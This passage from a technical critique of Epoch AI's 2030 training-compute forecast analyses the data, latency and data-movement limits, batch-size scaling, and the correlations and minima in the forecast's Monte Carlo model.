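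| 240 | Nesov, one in 32 active | 6e27 | 5e28 | 2,800 trillion |

The central estimate of the data stock is large enough for a run of 2e29 FLOP only up to about 60 tokens per active parameter, three times the Chinchilla value. The objection therefore matters even if the factor is less than ten.

The ratio may not be that high at this scale. Nesov's figures apparently come from *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), in which Abnar, Shah and colleagues trained models at Apple with up to 98% of their experts inactive. They found that for a given amount of compute, sparser models did better, and the best ones had fewer active parameters and trained on more tokens. The pattern was similar at every compute budget they tried, but a run of 2e29 FLOP is 200 million times larger than their largest budget, 1e21 FLOP.

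In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to more than 280 models and found that the gap in tokens per active parameter between sparse and dense models narrows with scale. At 1e20 FLOP, their best model with 32 experts used 6.5 times as many tokens per active parameter as the best dense model, which is close to Nesov's figure. The ratio fell to 4 at 1e21 FLOP and 2.4 at 1e22. If that trend continued, the gap would disappear long before 2e29 FLOP. But extending the trend much further would mean that sparse models need less data per active parameter than dense ones, so it probably can't be extrapolated that far. Their dense models also did best with only about 5 tokens per parameter, a quarter of the Chinchilla value, which shows how much these ratios depend on the data and the set-up.

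Research from 2026 supports the direction of the effect more than its size. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* again found that greater sparsity lowers the best number of active parameters at every budget tested. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* examines theoretically when adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents. In those cases, the extra demand for data would remain a roughly constant multiple as models grew, as Nesov assumes.

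Epoch AI found that the training datasets of leading language models grew 2.7x a year. Under the Chinchilla rule, data only needs to double each year when compute grows 4x, so developers have been raising the number of tokens per parameter. Nesov cites 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, both from 2025, up from 15 trillion for Llama 3. At 2.7x a year, a dataset of 40 trillion tokens would reach 500 trillion in about two and a half years, around the end of 2027.

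Developers also train dense models above the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters to save on running costs. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training at five times that ratio would exhaust public text a year earlier, at about 6e27 FLOP instead of 5e28.

### Ways around a shortage

A developer short of data can still do a larger run by adding parameters without adding tokens, which is known as undertraining. For example, training a dense model with 67 trillion parameters on 500 trillion tokens takes 2e29 FLOP. The model gets 7.5 tokens per parameter instead of 20, so it learns less than a model trained with the same compute and more data. Villalobos and colleagues modelled undertraining with a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens. They found that adding parameters could bring gains equivalent to a 100-fold increase in well-balanced compute, but that this required 100 to 1,000 times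 more compute, and progress then stopped. The data limit is therefore less strict than the power limit, since a developer can exceed it by using compute less efficiently.

The same reasoning weakens the objection about sparse models, because developers don't have to use them. If data is scarcer than compute, a denser model may make better use of the data, and the original conversion applies again. The developer would lose some of the efficiency that makes sparse models attractive, so a dense run of 2e29 FLOP would be less impressive than its size suggests.

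Epoch AI's estimate already counts a fivefold gain from repeating the data, so more passes would help less. Nesov cites experiments in which five passes were nearly as good as five times the data and up to 15 remained somewhat useful. He therefore thought a sparse run of 5e28 FLOP might just work with 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times, "but probably not that well". A commenter pointed out that the experiments used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. Much larger datasets already contain many explanations of the same things in different words, so repeating them may add less. Nesov replied that making up the shortage with bad new text can be worse than repeating good text. In one of the experiments, using the better half of a dataset twice gave better results than using the whole dataset.

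Reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute with much less human data, because people need to supply only the problems and a way to check the answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 generated trillions of tokens during training from tens of millions of tokens of human-made data. In spring 2025, Nesov doubted that reinforcement learning could replace pre-training. He cited a study in which models trained this way beat the original models when both had only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggests that the training mostly brought out abilities the models already had. But the method had been public for only months, and he expected the question to be largely settled by 2028.

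Reinforcement learning can also ease a data shortage without replacing pre-training. If half the compute in a 2e29 FLOP run went to reinforcement learning, pre-training would need about 580 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule instead of 820 trillion. Pre-training Nesov's sparsest model with that half of the compute would need 2,000 trillion tokens, which is still more than the central estimate of the stock.

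## The latency limit

Epoch AI estimated the latency limit at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. The low end is 15 times the headline figure of 2e29 FLOP, so latency alone would not prevent a run of that size. A related problem, the time chips spend moving data, may lower utilisation well before a run gets that large.

### Why more chips stop helping

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before it. Every batch must pass forward through the stack to make predictions, then backward to work out how to change the parameters, before the next batch can start. Extra chips can process more of a batch at once or divide a layer's calculations more finely, but they still have to process the layers and batches in order.

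Larger batches reduce the number of updates a model needs, because each batch gives an estimate of how the parameters should change, and more tokens make that estimate more accurate. At first, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates. Once the estimate is nearly exact, more tokens add little. The batch size beyond which the gains fade is called the critical batch size.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, restates a 2018 formula for this trade-off by McCandlish and colleagues:

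(K/K_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1

To reach a given quality, a training run needs K updates and D tokens. K_min is the fewest updates that would be enough with enormous batches, and D_min is the fewest tokens that would be enough with tiny ones. At the critical batch size, D_min/K_min, a run needs 2K_min updates and 2D_min tokens. Increasing the batch size beyond that can at most halve the number of updates.

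### One server

The shortest possible training time follows from the number of steps that have to happen in order:

T ≥ t × L × D/B

T is the duration of the run, t is the minimum time per layer for each batch, L is the number of layers, and D/B is the number of batches.

Epoch AI first estimated t for a single server with eight GPUs. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) had measured that an A100, the H100's predecessor, takes at least 4.5 microseconds to multiply two matrices, however small they are. The GPUs then need about 9.2 microseconds to combine their results, which brings the total to 13.7. A layer has four such multiplications in a row, and each batch goes through it forward and backward, so t is 8 × 13.7, or about 110 microseconds. Epoch AI used 120 microseconds in its example.

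Larger models also have more layers. Epoch AI used the relation L = 0.088 × N^0.27, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had fitted to the models in the Chinchilla study. With 20 tokens per parameter, the inequality becomes

N ≤ [T × B / (20 × 0.088 × t)]^(1/1.27)

For a nine-month run with 60 million tokens per batch, this gives about 670 trillion parameters. Epoch AI rounds that to 700 trillion, which corresponds to 6e31 FLOP under the Chinchilla rule. The model would have almost 900 layers. Each batch would take at least a tenth of a second, and the run would process more than 220 million batches.

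### Many servers

A real run of that size would need hundreds of millions of chips, and messages between servers take longer than messages within one. Epoch AI's formula for the time per multiplication, in microseconds, is

7.4 + 2 × (0.6 × G + 5 × log₂ S)

where S is the number of servers that have to combine their results and G is the number of GPUs taking part in each.

Epoch AI's example is a cluster of 300 million H100s that splits each matrix among 2,000 GPUs. Because the matrix is split along both rows and columns, each GPU combines results only with a group of about 45, the square root of 2,000. That group is spread across 16 servers, with an average of 2.75 GPUs in each. One multiplication then takes about 50 microseconds, and a layer takes 400 microseconds. The largest run that fits into nine months falls to 7e30 FLOP, about a ninth of the single-server figure.

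The calculation is circular, because a larger run needs more chips, more chips mean longer delays, and longer delays reduce the largest possible run. Appendix E of the 2024 paper deals with this by solving several equations together:

1. The number of chips is n = C/(T × H), where H is a chip's speed after allowing for utilisation.
2. Each chip must handle at least b_min tokens at a time, or it will spend more time reading from memory than calculating. This minimum is the chip's peak speed times the bytes per number, divided by twice its memory bandwidth. For an H100 using 8-bit numbers, it is about 330 tokens.
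3. The number of GPUs in a group that combines results is R = √(n × b_min/B).
4. The time per layer is t = 4 × [t_base + 2 × (3 × t_intra + t_inter × log₂(R/8))], where the three times are the fixed delay, the delay within a server and the delay between servers. The logarithm counts as zero if R is below 8.
5. The run takes T = t × L × D/B.

The third equation links the batch size to the delays. If each chip needs 330 tokens, a batch of 60 million tokens is enough to give separate tokens to only about 180,000 chips. With 300 million chips, about 1,650 must share each portion of the batch by splitting up the matrices, which is close to the 2,000 in the example. Larger batches therefore reduce both the number of updates and the delay in each.

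Epoch AI combined these equations with C = 6ND and the Chinchilla rule and solved them numerically. With batches fixed at 60 million tokens, the largest run was between 2e30 and 2e32 FLOP, and each layer took at least 270 to 400 microseconds. With batches that grow as the cube root of model size, the range was 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, with 290 to 440 microseconds per layer. Epoch AI adopted the range for growing batches as its latency limit.

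The cube root comes from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's conjecture that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the model's remaining avoidable error. As a model approaches the best possible predictions, it takes more tokens to tell in which direction it can still improve. Under the Chinchilla results, the avoidable error falls roughly as the cube root of model size.

Epoch AI wrote that growing batches would raise the limit by an order of magnitude, but in its ranges the low end rises only 1.5-fold and the high end falls by half. The difference may be small because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's version of the rule starts from GPT-3's batches of about 4 million tokens and reaches only about 75 million at 1e31 FLOP, close to the fixed batch size of 60 million. If batches instead grew from 60 million tokens at GPT-4's size, the limit would be around 5e32 FLOP.

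### How much the inputs matter

The main text of the 2024 paper multiplies the delay by eight for each layer, but Appendix E multiplies it by four. The factor of eight assumes that the GPUs combine results after each of a layer's four multiplications, in both the forward and backward passes, while the factor of four assumes that they do so once for each half of the layer. Both are defensible, since Epoch AI says GPUs synchronise after every one or two multiplications, depending on how the developer sets up the run. For the 300-million-chip cluster, the appendix's formula gives about 150 microseconds per layer with a factor of four and about 300 with a factor of eight, so eight better fits the published range of 270 to 400.

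With fixed batches, N is proportional to t^(−1/1.27) and compute is proportional to N², so halving the latency raises the limit by a factor of 2^(2/1.27), or about three. If batches grow as the cube root of model size, the limit rises more than fourfold. If four is the right multiplier, the published limit is too low, and latency would be even less of a constraint.

Halving the number of layers would also raise the limit threefold. In some experiments, removing up to half of the middle layers from a trained model reduced its performance only slightly, but nobody had shown that a model could do without those layers from the start of training. Shortening the run from nine months to two, the shortest that Epoch AI assumed, would lower the limit to about a tenth.

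Epoch AI also warned that combining results might take longer than it assumed for messages of intermediate size. A run at the headline scale of 2e29 FLOP leaves a lot of room for such an error. The model would have about 420 layers, so even at 400 microseconds per layer, a batch would take at least 0.17 seconds. A nine-month run allows 1.7 seconds per batch, ten times as much. Delays between distant data centres occur once per batch instead of once per layer, and at 0.11 seconds they would also fit within that time.

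Batch size could matter more. GPT-3 and Falcon-180B used about 4 million tokens per batch, compared with a rumoured 60 million for GPT-4. With batches of 4 million tokens, the calculation for many servers gives a limit of 1e29 to 1.5e29 FLOP, below the headline figure. Whether latency is a distant constraint therefore depends on how far batches can grow.

### How fast the critical batch size grows

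The best direct evidence came out two months after Epoch AI's estimate, in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* by Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024). They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters at different batch sizes and counted the updates each needed to reach a target quality. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one at which a model needs at most 20% more updates than it would if doubling the batch size always halved the number of updates.

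They then varied model size and data separately. With the data held fixed, larger models had almost the same critical batch size, which grew only as the 0.09 power of the number of parameters. When they instead trained a model with 302 million parameters on more data, its critical batch size clearly grew. It is roughly a constant times D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. The constant is 17.75 in Epoch AI's version and 22.91 in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025).

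This gives a critical batch size of 21 to 27 million tokens for a run of GPT-4's size on about 8 trillion tokens, the number the Chinchilla rule suggests. The rumoured 60 million is two to three times that. For the 820 trillion tokens of the headline run, the same formula gives 180 to 230 million, so 60 million looks cautious for 2030 even if the rumour is wrong. Using the formula with the 17.75 coefficient in Epoch AI's inequality, with 400 microseconds per layer, raises the latency limit to about 1e33 FLOP.

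However, the largest models in those experiments would have used about 24 billion tokens under the Chinchilla rule, so applying the result to 820 trillion tokens extrapolates it more than 30,000-fold. Newer studies show how uncertain that extrapolation is. Schaipp compared four formulas for the optimal batch size, which gives the best model for a fixed amount of data and differs from the critical batch size. Their exponents range from 0.38 to 0.69. At 820 trillion tokens, they give batch sizes from about 65 million tokens (assuming text sequences of 4,096 tokens) to 1.6 billion. Two of the formulas give about 190 million, but both come from the same set of training runs.

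Small changes in which of those runs are included also have a large effect on the predicted batch size. When Schaipp fitted a simple power law to all of them, the exponent was 0.584. Leaving out the runs with the most data for each model size lowered it to 0.468. At the headline scale, that reduces the predicted batch from 240 million tokens to 60 million.

Some evidence suggests that the critical batch size is larger than Zhang and colleagues found. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a test on 10.4 billion tokens, for which the formula from Zhang and colleagues predicts a critical size of about 1 million tokens. Batches of 2 million tokens gave almost the same result as smaller ones. But the two studies used different criteria and training methods, so the comparison is rough.

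The largest developers probably know more about batch size than the published research shows. Epoch AI suspected that leading labs had their own unpublished formulas, and according to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the theory behind changing batch size during large runs has still not been disclosed. The published measurements make batches of 60 million tokens plausible for a run of 2e29 FLOP, and at that batch size latency is unlikely to prevent the run.

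### When utilisation starts to fall

A training run can become inefficient long before it reaches the latency limit. Under the Chinchilla rule, the compute for a whole run grows with the square of model size. Unless batch size also grows quickly, the compute for processing each batch grows only about in proportion to model size. To train a larger model in the same time, a developer therefore has to split each batch's work among more chips, with each chip doing a smaller share.

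A chip runs below its full speed when matrix multiplications are split into pieces that are too small. Multiplying two square matrices with sides of length d takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² reads and writes, so as d shrinks, the arithmetic falls faster than the data movement. An H100 can perform about 300 multiplications and 300 additions at 8-bit precision in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory, so square matrices need sides of about 900 to use its full speed. Chips also have to exchange results over links that are slower than their own memory.

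Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to find out when this becomes serious. It tries every way of dividing a run among chips by tokens, layers, parts of a matrix and, in sparse models, experts. For a given amount of compute, it looks for the smallest cluster that can finish the run in three months. They defined the end of efficient scaling as the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

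On H100s, that point came at 2e28 FLOP for dense models and 7e28 for sparse ones, both below the headline figure. Three-month runs above about 2e31 FLOP were impossible at any utilisation, because latency alone would take up all the time.

That second figure is close to Epoch AI's latency limit, although the inputs were different. The simple version of the calculation assumed batches of 4 million tokens and a three-month training run, which lower the limit, but only 100 layers and 36 microseconds per layer, which raise it. It also assumed a network in which delays don't grow with the number of servers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the number of layers and the batch size to grow at similar rates, so their effects would roughly cancel. They warned that the result could be off by a factor of 10 to 100.

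In its August 2024 estimate, Epoch AI mentions the memory problem only in a footnote, acknowledging that memory would probably limit training runs before latency did on the hardware of the time. If utilisation were 20% instead of the 40% assumed for the power and chip limits, a six-month run on 8 GW would reach 1.2e29 FLOP rather than 2.4e29, and the central estimate of the chip limit would fall from 9e29 to 4.5e29. Larger runs would lose more, so the high ends of the power and chip ranges are the most doubtful.

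Unlike latency, limited bandwidth makes runs more expensive rather than impossible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that once bandwidth is the constraint, utilisation typically falls with the third or fourth root of the number of chips. Using 8 to 16 times as many chips would then halve utilisation but make the run 4 to 8 times faster. Once latency is the constraint, adding chips does not make the run any faster.

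In Epoch AI's formula, the largest efficient run also grows with the square of its duration, because a longer run gives each chip more time for each piece of work and the developer needs fewer chips. The limit of 2e28 FLOP for three months becomes 8e28 for six and 1.8e29 for nine. A dense run of 2e29 FLOP on H100s would therefore have to last a little over nine months to stay efficient, just outside Epoch AI's assumed range. A sparse run of that size could stay efficient in about five months, but it might need far more data.

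These results assume that the critical batch size grows slowly, reaching about 39 million tokens for a dense run of 2e29 FLOP. When Epoch AI used Zhang and colleagues' steeper formula in the simulator, utilisation began to fall at about 3e30 FLOP instead of 2e28, well above the headline estimate. An even steeper formula from the Chinese developer DeepSeek moved that point to 3e33 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered rather optimistic. The assumption of 40% utilisation is therefore reasonable if the measurements on small models hold at much larger scales. Otherwise, the headline run needs more time or better hardware.

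### What better hardware could repair

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated improved versions of the H100. The table shows the largest three-month run, in FLOP, that each could carry out efficiently with slowly growing batches.

| Hardware | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| H100s with standard links | 2e28 | 7e28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1e29 | 7e28 |
| Links between all chips as fast as those within a server | 4e29 | 7e29 |
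| Both improvements | 5e31 | 1e32 |
| Both, with unlimited network bandwidth | 9e31 | 6e32 |

Faster links alone would be enough for the headline run. In 2024 most clusters had fast links only within servers of eight GPUs, but Nvidia's SuperPOD design extended them to 32 servers, or 256 GPUs. In a separate calculation of bandwidth alone, such links raised the bandwidth limit for dense models so far that latency became the constraint on efficient runs, at about 3e30 FLOP. That result assumes fast links among all the chips that share a matrix, and there may be more than 256 of them, so the simulated figure of 4e29 FLOP is a safer guide.

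Shorter delays will be harder to get. Since 2017, latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of chip performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought a tenfold reduction was perhaps the most that current technology could achieve. Developers can also reduce delays by changing the network or its software. For example, Meta wrote its own version of Nvidia's communication software for Llama 3.1 and claimed it saved tens of microseconds per exchange.

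Faster chips can make the data movement problem worse. In the paper's equations for ordinary servers, the largest efficient run is proportional to the fourth power of network bandwidth and the square of memory bandwidth, divided by the fourth power of chip speed. Doubling only chip speed cuts this limit to one-sixteenth, while doubling all three raises it fourfold. The H100 has a slightly lower limit than the A100 because its bandwidth didn't keep up with its speed.

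If memory and network bandwidth kept pace with the ninefold gain in chip speed that Epoch AI assumed by 2030, the limit for an efficient three-month run would rise 81-fold, to about 1.6e30 FLOP. If bandwidth lagged as it did between the A100 and the H100, the limit would stay near 2e28 or fall, and the run Epoch AI estimated for 2030 would need larger batches or a longer training time.

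## How the distributions were built and the minimum taken

Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation to produce the ranges for the four limits. It fitted a curve to three guessed percentiles of each input and specified how strongly some inputs are correlated. The same model can produce ranges for years before and after 2030.

### From three guesses to a curve

The curves are metalog distributions. A metalog is a family of curves defined by a formula for percentiles: it takes a probability p and returns the value that the input has a chance p of falling below. With three guesses to fit, the formula needs three constants:

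M(p) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)) + c × (p − 0.5) × ln(p/(1 − p))

At p = 0.5 the logarithms are zero, so a is the median. The constant b sets the width of the curve and c makes it lopsided. If q10, q50 and q90 are the three guesses, then a = q50 and

b = (q90 − q10)/4.394

c = (q90 + q10 − 2 × q50)/1.758

For example, the three percentiles for the growth of American data-centre capacity are 10%, 15% and 30% a year, so the formula gives b = 4.55 and c = 5.69. The middle half of the distribution runs from 11.6% to 21.6% a year, and there is a 1% chance of growth above 49%.

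A metalog can match three lopsided guesses like these exactly. A bell curve has only two constants, so it can generally match only two of the three. The metalog formula describes a valid distribution only if the median lies between about 17% and 83% of the way from the low guess to the high one.

The formula can also produce impossible values. In the example, data-centre capacity would shrink in about one draw in 6,600. Epoch AI therefore ruled out negative growth and kept percentages between 0% and 100%. Below the 10th percentile and above the 90th, the formula determines each curve's shape, because nobody estimated values there.

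### Linking the inputs

Some inputs probably rise and fall together. Heavy investment in AI, for example, would expand both chip production and the power supply. Epoch AI linked such inputs with a Gaussian copula, a method that makes variables move together without changing their individual curves. It works in three steps:

1. Draw one number for each input from a standard bell curve, with the chosen correlations between the numbers.
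2. Convert each number into the percentile it occupies on the bell curve.
3. Read the input's value at that percentile from its own metalog curve.

The strength of each link is given as a Spearman's rho (ρ), which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). To produce a given ρ, the numbers in the first step need a correlation of 2 × sin(πρ/6), which is 0.52 when ρ is 0.5. With that correlation, if a draw puts data-centre growth at its 84th percentile, about 26% a year, the growth of chip production centres on its 70th percentile instead of its 50th, with a lot of scatter.

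These are the correlations that Epoch AI used:

| Inputs | Spearman's rho | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| US data-centre power growth and chip production growth | 0.5 | Large investments in chips will come with investments in power |
| US data-centre power growth and the size of the largest campus | 0.5 | Large new campuses suggest that total power is growing faster |
| US data-centre power growth and bandwidth between sites | 0.3 | A large effort on power probably means one on bandwidth too |
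| Run duration and US data-centre power growth | 0.5 | If power is a large constraint, developers will train for longer |
| Run duration and chip production growth | 0.5 | If chip manufacturing is a large constraint, developers will train for longer |
| Run duration and growth in chip efficiency | −0.7 | If chips improve slowly, runs could get longer |
| Stocks of text, images and video (each pair) | 0.7 | If one kind of data is plentiful, the others probably are too |

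The correlation of 0.7 in the last row widens the data range. When the three stocks are independent, a high draw for text often comes with a low one for video, and part of the uncertainty cancels out. If the stocks were equal in size and equally uncertain, the correlation would make the range of their total about 1.6 times as wide on a logarithmic scale.

The estimate includes no correlation between the data inputs and power or chips. That seems reasonable for the amount of material on the internet, which doesn't depend on the number of power stations.

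In a Gaussian copula, extreme outcomes are less connected than ordinary ones. With a rho of 0.5, when one input is in its lowest tenth, the other is too about one time in three, but for the lowest hundredth this falls to about one in seven. A collapse in AI investment could push power and chips to very low growth at the same time, and the model may give that combination too low a probability. This affects the low ends of the ranges more than the middles.

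### The sign of the duration correlations

Two of the correlations have the wrong sign, given the reasons offered for them. Epoch AI argues that developers will train for longer if power is a large constraint. Power is a larger constraint when its supply grows slowly, so the correlation between power growth and run length should be negative, but the table has 0.5 instead of −0.5. The correlation for chip production has the same problem. The argument for chip efficiency has the same form, and its correlation is correctly negative.

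Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also supports a negative sign. It extrapolates the growth in training times to year-long runs around 2029 (90% interval: 2026 to 2036) and suggests that developers could respond to a limit on duration by adding hardware faster. In that argument, longer runs and more hardware are substitutes, so a developer short of one would want more of the other.

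The sign of the correlation matters because a run's size is the supply of hardware or power multiplied by the duration. With a positive correlation, large supplies tend to coincide with long runs, which widens the range of results. A negative correlation makes the two partly offset each other. The table shows the size of this effect, assuming supply and duration are both lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves. It uses the published supply ranges and durations of two to nine months, and leaves out uncertainty about chip efficiency.

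| Limit | Range of supply | Range of compute, rho = 0.5 | Range of compute, no correlation | Range of compute, rho = −0.5 | Published range of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW | 60-fold | 32-fold | 14-fold | 100-fold |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 54-fold | 29-fold | 13-fold | 50-fold |

The published ranges are much wider than a negative correlation would give. For chips, a positive correlation reproduces the published width almost exactly. For power, even a positive correlation gives too narrow a range, although rounding in the published figures could account for the difference. At 8 GW for six months, a run performs about 2.4e29 FLOP, or 5e27 per gigawatt per month. At that rate, 2 GW for two months gives 2e28 FLOP and 45 GW for nine months gives 2e30, the two ends of the published range for power.

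Other uncertain inputs could also have widened the power range. For a single campus, 1 to 5 GW of power and two to nine months of training would give about a 9-fold range of compute if the two were uncorrelated, but Epoch AI published a 30-fold range, from 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. Something else in the conversion from power to compute must vary, probably chip efficiency. Adding the same extra spread to power from many sites gives a range of about 130-fold with a positive correlation, 75-fold with no correlation and 40-fold with a negative correlation. The published 100-fold range is between the first two.

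So the simulation probably used the positive sign, which would make the contradiction more than a misprint in the table. Only the source code could confirm this. If the stated reasons are right, the published ranges for power and chips are too wide. Shrinking them in the proportions from the table would give about 4e28 to 9e29 FLOP for power and 2e29 to 2.5e30 FLOP for chips. The middle of each range would hardly move, because the correlation affects which input values occur together but doesn't change the typical value of each input.

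### The order of minima and maxima

For the power limit, the simulation compares three quantities in order. It first calculates the largest training run that one developer's share of AI power across many sites would allow, capping data-centre growth using forecasts of the country's total power supply.

The simulation then takes the smaller of that run and the one that bandwidth between the sites would allow. Last, it takes the larger of this result and the run that a single campus could support:

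power limit = max(campus, min(power from many sites, bandwidth))

The order matters because a single campus doesn't need long-distance links. Suppose that in one draw, power across many sites would allow 6e29 FLOP, bandwidth between them would allow 5e28, and one campus would allow 1e29. Bandwidth limits the distributed run to 5e28, so the developer does better on one campus and the overall limit is 1e29. If the simulation had compared the campus with the many sites first and applied bandwidth afterwards, it would wrongly have given a limit of 5e28.

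Neither comparison changes the published range of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP by much. The middle of the bandwidth range is about 2.4e30, roughly ten times the middle of the power range, so bandwidth mostly lowers the highest draws. The campus comparison should raise the low end, since a developer with little power elsewhere might still have a large campus. If the campus and the wider supply were independent, the low end would rise to about 5e28. Epoch AI gives 2e28 both before and after the comparison, so the model must link the two closely, presumably because the same run duration and chip efficiency apply to both and campus size is correlated with data-centre growth.

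The chip limit contains a minimum too, between projected chip production and the wafer cap.

Epoch AI says much less about the last step, combining the four limits. It describes each limit separately in its account of the model, and in the main text says only that the limits, "considered together", imply that runs of up to 2e29 FLOP would be feasible. A run needs power, chips, data and enough time, so the natural method is to take the lowest of the four limits in every draw. This gives a distribution for the largest feasible run, which can be used to find the median or the probability of reaching any particular size.

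### Why the median of the minimum is low

The median of a minimum can never be higher than the lowest of the separate medians. Suppose power has the lowest median, 2e29 FLOP. In half of the draws, power allows less than 2e29, so the minimum is also below 2e29. In the other half, the minimum may still be below 2e29 because of one of the other limits. The median of the minimum is therefore 2e29 or less.

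How far below depends on how often the other limits would prevent a run that power would allow. Replacing each simulated distribution with a lognormal curve that has the same published 10th and 90th percentiles gives a rough answer. This is an illustration, not Epoch AI's output.

| Limit | Median of the fitted curve (FLOP) | Chance of allowing 1e29 | Chance of allowing 2e29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e29 | 65% | 50% |
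| Chips | 7e29 | 90% | 80% |
| Data | 3.5e30 | 87% | 82% |
| Latency | 1.7e31 | nearly 100% | 99.9% |
| All four, if independent | 1e29 | 51% | 32% |

The bottom row multiplies the chances above it. For 2e29 FLOP, 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.82 × 0.999 gives roughly a one-in-three chance that all four limits allow a run of that size. The median of the minimum is about 1e29, half the headline figure, and the 80% interval is about 1.2e28 to 6e29.

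Independence is the wrong assumption for power and chips, because the same run duration applies to both and their growth rates are correlated. Correlation helps, since failures that happen together cost less than failures that happen separately:

| Assumption | Median of the minimum (FLOP) | Chance that all four allow 2e29 |
|---|---|---|
| All four independent | 1.0e29 | 32% |
| Power and chips correlated at 0.6, the others independent | 1.2e29 | 38% |
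| Power and chips perfectly correlated, the others independent | 1.3e29 | 41% |
| All four perfectly correlated | 2.0e29 | 50% |

With perfect correlation, every limit is at the same percentile in each draw, so the minimum is nearly always the power limit. But the model doesn't tie data to the hardware inputs, so the correlation can't be perfect. The correlation of 0.6 is a rough estimate based on the shared inputs and printed correlations. It puts the median of the minimum at about 1.2e29 and the chance of reaching 2e29 at a little under 40%.

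At growth of 4x a year, training compute doubles every six months, so a median of 1e29 FLOP instead of 2e29 would delay a 2e29 run by only about half a year.

Changing the inputs can move the probability in either direction. The figures below all start from the independent case, where it is 32%:

- With 50 GW of American AI capacity in 2030 instead of 30, as EPRI thought possible, the power limit rises by two-thirds and the chance becomes 40%.
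- With unlimited power, it is 65%, because chips and data can still fall short.
- With unlimited data, it is 40%.
- With 11% of the world's chips and AI power in one run instead of 26%, it is about 15%, before allowing for runs on a single campus.
- With the narrower ranges that negative duration correlations would give, it is 37%, and the median of the minimum rises to 1.4e29.

The data curve is the least certain of the four. Its fitted median of 3.5e30 FLOP is only the logarithmic midpoint of a very wide range. Epoch AI's central figures for text, images and video, increased by 50%, give about 6e29 FLOP. A metalog distribution with that median and the endpoints of the published range is strongly skewed toward high values. It gives only a 68% chance that there will be enough data for a 2e29 FLOP run, which would lower the overall chance to 27%.

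### What 2e29 is the estimate of

It is unclear from the published text whether 2e29 FLOP is the median of the joint minimum or the midpoint of the power range. The text describes 2e29 as the result of considering the limits together, which suggests the joint minimum. But 2e29 is also exactly the midpoint of the power range on a logarithmic scale, and it is close to the 2.4e29 FLOP that 8 GW, the central power estimate, would allow in six months.

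The second reading fits the numbers better. If the four limits were independent and power kept its published spread, the median power limit would have to be about 7.5e29 FLOP for the joint median to be 2e29. That is about three times what 8 GW allows in six months. Correlation between the limits would narrow the difference, but only perfect correlation among all four would remove it. Extending past growth in training compute to 2030 also gives 2e29, and Epoch AI may have just checked that a run of this size was feasible under every limit.

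Epoch AI's wording doesn't settle whether 2e29 FLOP is a median, a rough ceiling or the top of a range, because "up to" could describe any of them. Epoch AI uses "likely" and "very likely", but also writes without any hedge that runs of up to 2e29 FLOP "will be feasible".

"Very likely" is the hardest wording to defend. The published 10th percentiles for power, chips and data are all below 2e29 FLOP, so each has at least a 10% chance of falling short. The chance that all three are high enough for 2e29 FLOP is therefore less than 90%, whatever the shapes of the distributions and however they are correlated. If they are independent, it is less than 73%.

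If "likely" means at least a two-in-three chance and "very likely" at least nine in ten, a run of about 5e28 FLOP is likely to be feasible and one of about 1.2e28 FLOP is very likely to be. This uses the fitted curves and treats them as independent. The two runs would use about 2,500 and 600 times GPT-4's training compute, well short of 10,000 times.

Epoch AI says it was conservative. If that means its supply estimates are deliberately low, the true chance of reaching 2e29 is higher than the ranges imply, which could close part of this gap. But if the four limits are independent, all of them would have to be almost four times higher for a two-in-three chance, and 16 times higher for nine in ten. Raising the power limit alone would achieve neither, because chips and data together hold the chance to 65%.

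Some of Epoch AI's cautious choices lower the estimate enough to matter, especially leaving out synthetic data and any power supply beyond existing forecasts. The assumption that 80% of a developer's chips will go into one run raises the estimate, and it affects both the power and chip limits. Which effect is larger can't be determined from the published ranges, so they don't establish whether the estimate as a whole is conservative. A reader who accepts Epoch AI's reasons for expecting more power, more chips and useful synthetic data could reasonably call a 2e29 FLOP run "likely", but one who takes the ranges at face value should put its probability below 50%.

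Epoch AI's later *Power demands of frontier AI training* is more guarded, warning that the growth needed for runs of 4 to 16 GW by 2030 may not be feasible, especially towards the upper end. A lognormal curve fitted to the 2024 supply range of 2 to 45 GW gives about a 76% chance of at least 4 GW and a 33% chance of at least 16 GW. These odds are consistent with the warning but not with the earlier "very likely".

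Adding another limit can lower the minimum but never raise it, and the 2024 calculation includes no limit for moving data within and between chips. Epoch AI later wrote that training runs might reach data-movement bottlenecks in about three years. If better networks and larger batches had an independent 80% chance of making a run of 2e29 FLOP practical, the estimated chance that such a run is feasible would fall from 32% to 26%. This adjustment treats data movement as a hard limit, although it mainly makes runs more expensive.

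## Feasible runs and expected runs

Even if all four limits allow a run of 2e29 FLOP, a developer must still decide to pay for it. Epoch AI left that decision out of its 2024 model, calling a thorough analysis of investment "beyond the scope of this report". It described such spending only as "at least plausible".

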